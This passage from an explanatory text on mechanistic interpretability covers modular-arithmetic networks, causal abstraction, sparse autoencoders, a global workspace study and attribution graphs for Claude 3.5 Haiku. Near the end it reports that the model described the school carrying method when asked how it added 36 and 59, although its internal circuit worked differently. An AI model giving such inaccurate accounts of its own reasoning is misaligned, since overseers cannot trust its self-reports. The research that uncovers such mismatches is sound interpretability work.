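This is strong evidence because removing everything but the five frequencies should have harmed the network's performance if it had also been using another method. The remaining 79 hidden units fit the simple formula less well, so the algorithm is a very good approximation to this network but not a complete description of it.

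The network developed this algorithm gradually. It first memorised the training pairs and failed on the others, then got nearly all of the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training set, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues went back to saved copies of the network and removed the five frequencies from each. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, removing them damaged the answers on the training pairs more and more, so the network was coming to depend on the circle. Yet the intact network's loss stayed flat throughout this period, on both the training pairs and the others, so its internal organisation was changing without any change in performance. A neuroscientist could hardly have found this out about a brain, so Cummins was right here about the advantage of studying networks.

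The conditions were unusually good, however. Mathematicians understand modular addition completely, and the training data contained nothing else. The network had 128 numbers to represent each input and needed about ten, so superposition offered little benefit. It had a little over 200,000 weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a large language model. Even so, Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis took a great deal of manual effort and that larger models would need more automatic methods. Vilas and colleagues object more generally that researchers who start with small networks assume, without any guarantee, that their methods will eventually work on large ones.

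It also mattered that they used the right mathematical tool. The same Fourier transform gives a confusing picture of networks that have learned modular multiplication, in which every frequency seems to matter. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this confusion comes from the tool. Every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 if we wrap round at 7:

| Power of 3 | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ | 3⁶ |
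|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after dividing by 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

To multiply 3 by 6 and find the remainder after dividing by 7, one can write both numbers as powers of 3, add the exponents, 1 and 3, to get 4, and look up the remainder of 3⁴, which is 4. The ordinary product, 18, leaves the same remainder. When a transform arranges the numbers by these exponents, only a few frequencies matter, and the network turns out to multiply by adding on a circle. Earlier researchers could examine every weight and activation of such networks, but they missed this because they had not arranged the numbers by exponent.

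Researchers who know what to look for can find it in quite different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a network that generates a picture of the sum.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that this is not the only way a network can learn to add. They trained two small transformers to add modulo *p* = 59. One had ordinary attention and used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which the paper calls the clock. The other had the same layers, but its attention combined the inputs with fixed, equal strengths, and it used a different algorithm. Both gave the right answer every time.

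The clock algorithm has to multiply the cosines and sines of one input by those of the other, which ordinary attention allows. With fixed attention, the network can only add the two positions, so it uses their midpoint. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle. These lines divide the circle into slices, so Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the pizza. The network finds the answer from the slice that contains the midpoint.

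The midpoint of two numbers on opposite sides of the circle is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. The pizza's score for the right answer is therefore the clock's score multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The following pairs all add up to 2 when *p* = 7 and *k* = 1:

| Inputs | Steps apart | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
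|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 and 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 6 and 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

A network can make up for this weakness by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be neighbours on another. On the circle with *k* = 2, 6 and 3 are one step apart and score 0.90. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with one circle, it got only about a third of its answers right. With three circles it got 91% right, while the clock network with three circles still made no mistakes.

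The dependence on the gap between the inputs is an incidental effect, like M2's linearity effect. Someone who saw only the answers would never notice it, because the two networks are weakly equivalent. As with the counting and comparing networks, response times would not help either, but the difference is visible in the scores. Zhong and colleagues measured the dependence on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the score for the right answer depends only on the gap. The result was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. After they reduced the pizza network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

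An incidental effect seldom identifies an algorithm completely. Zhong and colleagues found that the pizza network computes its scores in a more complicated way than their simplest version of the algorithm does, and they call any circuit that produces this pattern of scores a pizza. They also trained many networks with attention strengths between those of the two kinds. Networks were more likely to use the clock when attention was stronger and the pizza when layers were wider, and some may have combined the two.

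Most of the successful networks fit neither description. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in clear circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a complicated curve in three dimensions. Zhong and his colleagues left those networks for later study. So researchers may understand some algorithms best simply because those were the easiest to recognise.

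### One algorithm or several?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 14 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, it must be 1, 6 or 11. If it also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, it must be 11.

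That method needs a limit that splits into smaller factors, as 15 does, but 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version, in which each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. The table of scores for 5 + 4 shows how this could work. Candidates 1, 2 and 3 have positive scores with *k* = 1, and candidates 2, 5 and 6 have positive scores with *k* = 2. Only 2 is in both groups. In a real network, individual hidden units respond to such groups, and the final layer adds up their contributions.

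The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow with the logarithm of *p*, because each extra frequency rules out more wrong answers. Multiplying *p* by ten should therefore add about the same number of frequencies each time. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clocks, pizzas and networks without attention, over a wide range of limits. In networks without attention, with up to four layers, they could also replace every hidden unit's input with a fitted wave and still get every answer right. Transformers needed a more complicated formula after the first layer. When the limit was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that divide it, as expected if they were approximating the theorem.

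This is good evidence that the networks have something in common, but the clock and the pizza still differ. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to a general search method that two programmers might write in different ways, and they leave out how each network computes its waves. Whether the networks use one algorithm or two therefore depends on how much detail we count as part of the algorithm. We can ignore the difference when explaining why all the networks succeed, but we need it to predict which answers will fail first when a circle is damaged, because the pizza, unlike the clock, is weakest on numbers that are nearly opposite.

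The shared algorithm also doesn't explain how many frequencies these networks learn. The simplest ones, which have one hidden layer and no trainable representation of their inputs, learn every available frequency, which means 29 when the limit is 59. Networks with another layer or a trainable representation use only a handful. McCracken and colleagues discovered how to cause this change but do not know why it happens, even though mathematicians have understood the task for about 1,500 years.

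## Looking for a hypothesised algorithm inside a network

A researcher who can think of an algorithm for a task can test whether a trained network uses it by searching the network for states that behave like the algorithm's intermediate steps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher decides what the algorithm is before looking for where the network implements it. In the opposite strategy, "where-then-what", she first finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets its parts.

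What-then-where applies the top-down strategy to a network that already exists. Like Marr and Hildreth, the researcher has to come up with the algorithm herself, since Méloux and colleagues know of no systematic way to choose candidates. But she can test her guess much more directly than Marr and Hildreth could.

### Swapping a state between two runs

Weakly equivalent algorithms give the same answers, so a test of which one a network implements has to involve the network's internal states. The usual standard is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the algorithm's variables can be matched to parts of the network so that changing a variable and changing the matching part always have matching results.

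Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with an algorithm that answers "true" only if both of its inputs are true. It stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, and then checks whether both are true. Their network does the same task with two hidden units, writing true as 1 and false as 0:

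unit 1 = 0.94 × first input − 0.34 × second input

unit 2 = 0.34 × first input + 0.94 × second input

The network outputs "true" if the two activations add up to more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Unlike the networks described so far, it does not set negative sums to zero.

Suppose we match the algorithm's first variable to unit 1 and its second variable to unit 2. We can test this with an interchange intervention, which takes three runs. The first run uses a base input, here 0 and 1, and the second uses a source input, here 1 and 1. The third run uses the base input again, but we replace the activation of unit 1 with the value it had in the second run. We make the corresponding change to the algorithm, which then has "true" from the source in its first variable and "true" from the base in its second, so it answers "true". The network does not:

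| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |
| Base, with unit 1 from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | False |

The four possible inputs give 16 ways to choose a base and a source. This pair is the only one for which swapping unit 1 gives the wrong answer. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree, which here is 15/16, or about 94%.

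The network does use the algorithm, but we matched the variables to the wrong things. Each unit mixes the two inputs, as in the untidy taxi network. If we plot the activations of the two units on a graph, the network has turned the inputs through 20°. Turning the axes by the same angle gives two new coordinates:

first coordinate = 0.94 × unit 1 + 0.34 × unit 2

second coordinate = −0.34 × unit 1 + 0.94 × unit 2

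These coordinates equal the two inputs. If we swap the first coordinate instead of unit 1, the third run has coordinates 1 and 1. Rotating back to the original axes gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs "true". All 16 swaps now match the algorithm.

Interchange interventions can also rule out an algorithm, such as one in which the counting network compares its inputs, with one variable for "the first exceeds the second" and another for the reverse. With 0, 0 as the base, this algorithm outputs 1 if we copy the first variable from a run on 1, 0, and 0 if we copy it from a run on 0, 1. But the counting network's hidden units have the same activations for 1, 0 as for 0, 1, so copying any part of them must have the same result in both cases. The network therefore does not implement the comparing algorithm, however we match its hidden units to the variables.

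### Learning where to look

Earlier researchers tried out groups of units one after another, and so could only find variables that had units to themselves. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for directions instead. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many coordinates to give each variable. She then leaves the network's weights alone and uses gradient descent to find a rotation (the equivalent, in many dimensions, of turning the axes by 20°):

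1. Choose a base and a source, and work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap.
2. Rotate the network's activations, swap the chosen coordinates, rotate back and let the network finish its calculation.
3. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the network's answer moves closer to the algorithm's.

Designers can also do the reverse and train the network to match the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues first tried the method on a small network that receives four objects. The network should answer "true" if the first two objects and the last two objects both form matching pairs, or if neither pair matches. They tested three algorithms that differ in what they store before the final step. The table shows the interchange intervention accuracy for a network with 16 units in each layer. Guessing would give about 50%.

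| What the algorithm stores | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Whether the first pair matches | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| The first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

A search through groups of units had reached only 60% for the first algorithm, so it would have missed a nearly perfect match. Geiger and colleagues also checked whether the state for "the first pair matches" merely recorded the objects. They searched that state for the first object's identity and scored 51%, so they concluded that the network represents the relation itself.

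The same check changed their interpretation of a second network, BERT, a language model they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". Their candidate algorithm works out whether the word that differs in the first sentence implies its counterpart in the second ("taxi" implies "car") and whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. This algorithm matched the network perfectly. But the state that seemed to represent the relation between the two words could be split into one part for each word, with an accuracy of up to 98%. So despite the perfect match, the network was storing the two words separately at that layer and only worked out the relation between them later.

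Geiger and colleagues computed these scores on the same data they used to find the rotations, and they reported the best of three searches. A fairer measure would use bases and sources left out of the search.

### Several explanations that pass

More than one algorithm can match a network perfectly. To find out how often this happens, Méloux and colleagues trained a network on the same task as the counting and comparing networks, which is to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for a computer to check every circuit.

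Méloux and colleagues' candidate algorithms were short chains of logical steps. An algorithm could, for example, check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, or check whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is. They tested two algorithms against the network, and both matched it with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Together, the algorithms had 159 perfect matches to different parts of the network, even though the researchers counted only matches that met a further condition.

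Starting from circuits did not identify a single explanation either. They found 85 circuits that performed the task perfectly on their own. Each had an average of about 536 interpretations whose logical steps fitted the activations, for a total of 45,543.

The counting network cannot be using the comparing algorithm, because its hidden units do not record which input was 1. A network with more units can keep that information, so several algorithms may fit it. Larger networks did have more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

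Some of this variety is harmless. If one algorithm matches two parts of a network, the network may do the same computation twice. Méloux and colleagues count these as conflicting explanations because they identify different causes of the output, but a researcher who only wants to know the algorithm need not choose between them. It is a bigger problem for her if two algorithms match, because they may give different predictions for inputs she has not tried.

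Rival algorithms can also agree unusually easily on this task because it has only four inputs, apart from added random noise. A more demanding task might rule out more of them. Méloux and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained each network on several logical tasks at once. The number of explanations fell as they added tasks, up to four. They also found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Because they counted circuits rather than algorithms, this doesn't show that several algorithms would match the network. Still, it gives no reason to expect the problem to disappear in large networks, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks it does should explain why.

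### When the mapping does the work

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what would happen if researchers could use any reversible mapping between the network's activations and a new set of coordinates. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that meets five conditions:

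- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if there are infinitely many. This is true of all finite texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network's layers have enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

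The theorem covers swaps like those above, in which the new value comes from a run on another input. In rough outline, if every input produces different activations, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input from them and calculate all the algorithm's variables. A swap usually creates a combination of values that no ordinary input produces. Nothing determines in advance which activations should correspond to this combination, so one can choose activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. The match is then perfect even if the algorithm is only in the mapping and not in the network.

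The counting network does not meet the second condition, so no mapping could make it compare its inputs. Sutter and colleagues think that large networks usually do meet it, at least approximately. They proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet it, if we ignore numerical rounding. Language models with large vocabularies can in theory fail the third condition, though they seem able to produce every output in practice.

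Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such mappings by gradient descent, because a proof that a mapping exists does not show that anyone can find it. They repeated the experiment with four objects, replacing the rotation with a small reversible neural network. The fit had become much worse in the third layer with rotations, but with the more flexible mapping, the algorithm that stores whether each pair matches scored nearly perfectly in every layer. It even scored over 80% on a network with random weights. The algorithm that stores the first object still scored only about 50%, apparently because this mapping was not flexible enough.

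They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the person giving is the first or the second one named, and it answers with the other name. The models ranged from 31 million to 410 million weights, and only the larger ones learned the task. Yet flexible mappings matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match reached 100% on models with random weights, which could not do the task at all.

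The theorem does not cover these last results, because its fifth condition excludes networks that fail at the task. The results are separate evidence that a flexible mapping can supply an algorithm that a network lacks. Geiger and colleagues had seen a milder version of this when they used rotations as the mapping. Small untrained networks scored near chance, but scores rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. They suggested that a larger random network contains more accidental structure for the search to exploit.

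### How to make the test stricter

The simplest answer to Sutter and colleagues is to keep using rotations or other linear mappings. Their own experiments give this some support. In the largest Pythia model they tested, the score for linear mappings rose during training along with the model's ability to do the task, whereas the most flexible mapping scored nearly 100% throughout. But linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so these mappings too may have learned part of the task.

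Linear mappings can also miss an algorithm that the network realises. Researchers have found that some networks encode certain features non-linearly, and an algorithm that uses those features might fail the test. Sutter and colleagues use the term "non-linear representation dilemma" for the choice between a mapping that may miss the algorithm and one that may seem to show an algorithm the network doesn't realise. They recommend linear mappings when there is reason to think that the network encodes the relevant features linearly. A researcher who follows this advice needs to know something about how the network represents information before she can test how it uses that information.

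Another safeguard is to test the mapping on new material. Sutter and colleagues' mappings worked on new sentences when the names were familiar, but a mapping trained on one set of names scored low on another. A mapping that captured the network's own way of tracking who gives and who receives should not depend on the names. This test is hard to pass by memorising, but passing it does not rule out other algorithms. It would also help to report the score of the same kind of mapping on an untrained network of the same size, since a score of 90% is weak evidence if the untrained network scores 80%.

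Méloux and colleagues also consider choosing the simplest explanation, but they doubt that a researcher should reject an entirely different explanation just for having one more unit. They suggest enforcing causal abstraction more strictly, so that an explanation has to account for all of the network's states or give a causal reason for leaving some out. They also cite Vilas and colleagues' proposal that researchers test an explanation in several ways, as neuroscientists do. Nanda and colleagues came close to this with their adding network.

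One might also accept several explanations as valid. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. If a researcher only wants to predict or control a network, two algorithms that do this equally well may both be good enough. But a researcher who accepts both gives up the original aim of finding out which algorithm the network uses. Accepting both also works only as long as the two algorithms make the same predictions.

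### Looking for concepts

Representation engineering, which Andy Zou and colleagues called "top-down" in 2023, looks for concepts, such as honesty, rather than algorithms. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) use a method of this kind as one step in a larger study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. To find a direction for a concept, they ask a model to talk about the concept and record the activations just before the answer begins. They then subtract the average activations for 100 other concepts, which leaves what is distinctive about this one.

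Finding such a direction answers a different question from distributed alignment search. It concerns what a state represents, so in Davies and Khakzar's terms it is semantic interpretation. A direction for "taxi" does not explain how a model concludes that someone in a taxi is in a car. Two networks could represent the same concepts but combine them by different algorithms. Representation engineering can still help someone looking for an algorithm, since she needs to know what a network represents before she can work out how it uses those representations.

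### A theory of the mind as a guide

Gurnee and colleagues took their main hypothesis from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that run in parallel, and people are unaware of most of them. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many of these processes can use it. Anthropic's summary of the study, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), contrasts adjusting one's posture, which people do without noticing, with deliberately planning where to go shopping.

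Gurnee and colleagues took five properties of the workspace from this research and looked for states with the same properties in Anthropic's Claude models. They began with states that a model can put into words, and invented the Jacobian lens to find them. The lens measures how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the words the model produces, immediately or later. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts to find states that a model could report in many contexts. This gives a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. They define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

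They then tested the J-space for the other properties. Here is one example for each:

| Property | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model can report it | Replace "soccer" with "rugby" after asking the model to think of a sport | The model says it thought of rugby |
| The model can control it | Ask the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence | "Nine" and then "seven" appear in the J-space |
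| The model reasons with it | Replace "ant" with "spider" in a question about the number of legs | The model answers 8, not 6 |
| Many processes can use it | Replace "Spanish" with "French" while the model reads a Spanish passage | It names the language as French and gives "Bonjour" as the word for "hello" |
| Routine processes do without it | Make the same replacement while the model continues the passage | It carries on in Spanish |

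The theory therefore came before the measurement. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) write in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the theory inspired the search, and that the researchers identified the J-space only by whether the model could report its contents. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory, and Anthropic invited them to comment on the study.

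The order affects how strongly the results support the hypothesis. The first row of the table is weak evidence, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's words. The other four properties follow less directly from this, so the J-space could have failed those tests. Sutter and colleagues' objection also has less force here, because the lens was not trained to make the model look like a workspace, whereas a mapping is trained to make a network look like an algorithm.

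Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-space with the rest of the model's activations. They split the direction for each concept into a part inside the J-space, which typically accounted for only 6–7% of its variance, and a part outside it. They then tried to change the item the model reported by swapping one part or the other, with both scaled to the same strength. Swapping the inside part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. In another commentary in the collection, Neel Nanda reports that he replicated some of the study's findings on a different model, whose weights are public.

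The match with the theory is incomplete. In the brain, activity in the workspace sustains itself through loops, but a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction for each token it produces. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate processors that share the workspace. They do not claim that the model has the whole structure the theory attributes to the brain, and they take no position on whether it has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache note that information seems to enter the brain's workspace all at once or not at all, and they do not consider this fully demonstrated in the model. Later analyses did find that when the evidence was ambiguous, the J-space soon settled on one interpretation.

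"Global workspace" also describes an organisation, not an algorithm. It specifies that some states are widely available, but not the steps a model takes to work out that a spider has eight legs. Many algorithms could use the same workspace. Dehaene and Naccache agree that the findings are compatible with some other theories of consciousness, though they think those theories offer less guidance about what to look for.

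Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who also contributed to the collection of commentaries, distinguish three claims that the study might support. The weakest is that the model can report and reason with some of its states more easily than others, and they think the evidence for this is strong. A stronger claim is that these states form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and how other processes use it. The strongest is that the stream has the full structure of a global workspace. They are not convinced of the second claim, and therefore not of the third. The lens selects directions that strongly affect the model's output, so these directions might influence many processes for unrelated reasons.

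Evidence about shared mechanisms could settle this. Gurnee and colleagues found that certain attention heads (the units that make up a transformer's attention) copy J-space directions better, on average, than others. Butlin and colleagues point out that the same result would appear if each head carried only a fragment of the J-space. They would find the evidence more convincing if the same heads copied most of the J-space accurately.

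## Building an explanation up from a network's parts

Researchers who work from the bottom up hope to find algorithms that nobody has thought of, which distributed alignment search cannot do because it tests an algorithm that somebody has already proposed. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, describes mechanistic interpretability as "studying small pieces without an a priori theory". The researcher finds the features that a network represents, traces how they affect one another, groups connected features into circuits, and only then says what the circuits do.

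Olah admits that this is a strange way to approach the questions people care about, but he prefers it because he thinks top-down searches are easily misled. For example, image-recognition networks reliably contain a detector for dog heads. A researcher who expects to find one might train a probe, a simple test that takes a weighted sum of a layer's activations. The probe may work on a layer that has detected only snouts, fur and eyes, because together these predict a dog's head very well. She would then wrongly conclude that this layer detects dog heads, when the network does so only in a later layer.

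If a circuit is small enough, anyone can check a statement about it by reasoning mathematically from the weights, as with the counting network. But such a statement covers much less than the behaviour of a whole model. Olah hopes that researchers will build broader statements on these small ones, much as programmers write programs that reduce to machine instructions they rarely think about.

### Separating overlapping features

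Because of superposition, the parts to look for are directions rather than single units. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2023) looked for these directions with sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce the activations of one layer of a larger network. Its hidden layer usually has many more units than the layer it reproduces, and each hidden unit stands for a possible feature.

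The autoencoder first calculates how active each feature is, setting negative values to zero. It then multiplies each feature's direction by its activity and adds up the results:

*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *f*₁ is the activity of the first feature, *d*₁ is its direction, and *x̂* is the attempt to reproduce the original activations, *x*. In a simple version, gradient descent adjusts the autoencoder's weights to lower this loss:

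loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder reproduces the activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features. The researcher chooses its weight, *λ*. All the directions have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activities.

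The penalty is needed because different combinations of features may reproduce the same activations. In the example with dogs, boats and trees, a dog alone gave the activations 1 and 0. An activity of 1 for "dog" reproduces these exactly, but so do activities of 2 for "dog", 1 for "boat" and 1 for "tree", because the boat and tree directions add up to the opposite of the dog direction. With *λ* = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 if only "dog" is active and 0.4 if all three are, so training favours the description with one feature.

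The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly inaccurate. If the activity of "dog" falls from 1 to 0.95, the squared error rises from 0 to 0.0025 but the penalty falls from 0.1 to 0.095, so the total falls from 0.1 to 0.0975. Raising *λ* leaves fewer features active and makes the reproduction worse. Nothing in the loss refers to dogs, so somebody has to name each feature afterwards by looking at the pictures or texts on which it is active.

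### Tracing one answer

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed attribution graphs to explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features does not do. They used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that takes the input to a layer of hidden units and reproduces the layer's output, so its features can take the layer's place. In their cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features.

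They make an attribution graph for one prompt at a time:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its activations and attention.
2. Replace the hidden units with the transcoder's features, and keep the attention as it was in the recorded run. Add "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so that the output matches the original exactly.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activity by the weight of the link between them.
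4. Remove the features and links that contribute little to the answer.
5. Label the remaining features, and group those that play the same role.

With the attention fixed, the contributions add up. Suppose a "Dallas" feature with an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to a "Texas" feature. If a "state" feature contributes 0.5 and an error node 0.3, the "Texas" feature receives 2.8. A short prompt can produce millions of links. The fourth step typically removes about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

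Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one example, they prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" led to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together led to "Austin", though there was also a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the "Texas" features in the real model and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This resembles an interchange intervention, except that the researchers used the graph to choose what to swap.

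### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise when writing rhyming couplets. Because it produces one token at a time, it could write most of a line without regard to the rhyme, then choose a last word that fits both the sound and the sense. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it answered with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They then traced what caused the model to produce the word "rabbit".

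Important parts of the circuit were at the line break after "grab it", before the model had produced any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later made that word more likely. They also helped to produce the earlier word "like" by activating features for comparisons.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also replaced "rabbit" and "habit" with "green", which changed the last word only when they did so at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. In one poem, a line about a peaceful night became "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

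The interventions changed the rest of the line to suit the new ending, which is good evidence that the model sometimes chooses a rhyme before it writes the line. But Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have improvised, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the chosen word. The feature labels are also imprecise. In one example that the researchers present as a success, activating the "rabbit" feature produced a line ending in "hare".

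### Two routes to 95

Ameisen and colleagues traced how the same model adds 36 and 59. One route estimates the size of the answer: features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another finds the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (A route of intermediate precision also contributes.)

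The last-digit route depends on features that work like entries in an addition table, such as one for "6 plus 9". The network needs this intermediate step because of how its units combine their inputs. A unit adds up a contribution from each number and responds if the total is above a threshold. If a unit responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four contributions make up both pairs of totals. No single unit can therefore pick out the sums that equal 5 directly from the two numbers.

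To test the graph, the researchers reversed the activity of groups of features. Reversing the features for a last digit of 6 made the model answer 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for 9 should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits. Their stronger evidence is that disturbing the last-digit route left the estimate of size mostly intact, and disturbing the estimate did not affect the last-digit route.

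Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for "6 plus 9" active in texts that contain no sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, the model had to predict the year. The journal began in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. But the graph for this conversation contained the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. The two methods are weakly equivalent wherever the model adds correctly, so nobody could have discovered the mismatch from its answers.

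### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes, and even in those cases the researchers think they have described only a small fraction of the mechanism.

One reason is that the transcoder is an imperfect substitute for the model. Even with 30 million features, its error in reproducing the outputs of Claude 3.5 Haiku's hidden layers was about 22%. Ameisen and colleagues also ran a smaller, 18-layer model with features in place of hidden units and no correction for errors. Its most likely next token matched the original model's in only half the cases, though they had left out the easiest tokens. Correcting the errors makes the outputs match, but it does not guarantee that the features and the original units produce them in the same way. When the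 researchers changed a feature, the effects in the substitute and the original were similar one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers.

Because the method fixes the attention, the graphs show which information the model moved from one word to another, but not why. For a prompt that asked for the opposite of "small", the graph omitted an important interaction between the features for "opposite" and "large" because it seemed to run through the attention.

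The interventions are therefore essential. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the results, which makes it harder to adjust an explanation afterwards. But some agreement with the graph is automatic, because the method fixes the activations up to a chosen layer. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's answers the most important evidence, since these are not automatic. Some interventions also required unnaturally strong activations. For example, to make the model give a synonym for "small" instead of an opposite, they activated the synonym features at six times their usual strength.

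### Assumptions without a theory

Vilas and colleagues argue that bottom-up researchers make assumptions even without a theory. They have to choose which parts to study, how much detail to include, which behaviours to explain and what to disturb, and they rely on a person to interpret the results. Automatic methods also build in these choices. Vilas and colleagues compare the bottom-up approach with efforts to map all the connections in the brain, which some neuroscientists expected to lead to explanations of its capacities. They think these efforts disappointed partly because brain parts rarely match the steps of an algorithm one to one, and partly because nobody can search so many possibilities without some idea of what to look for.

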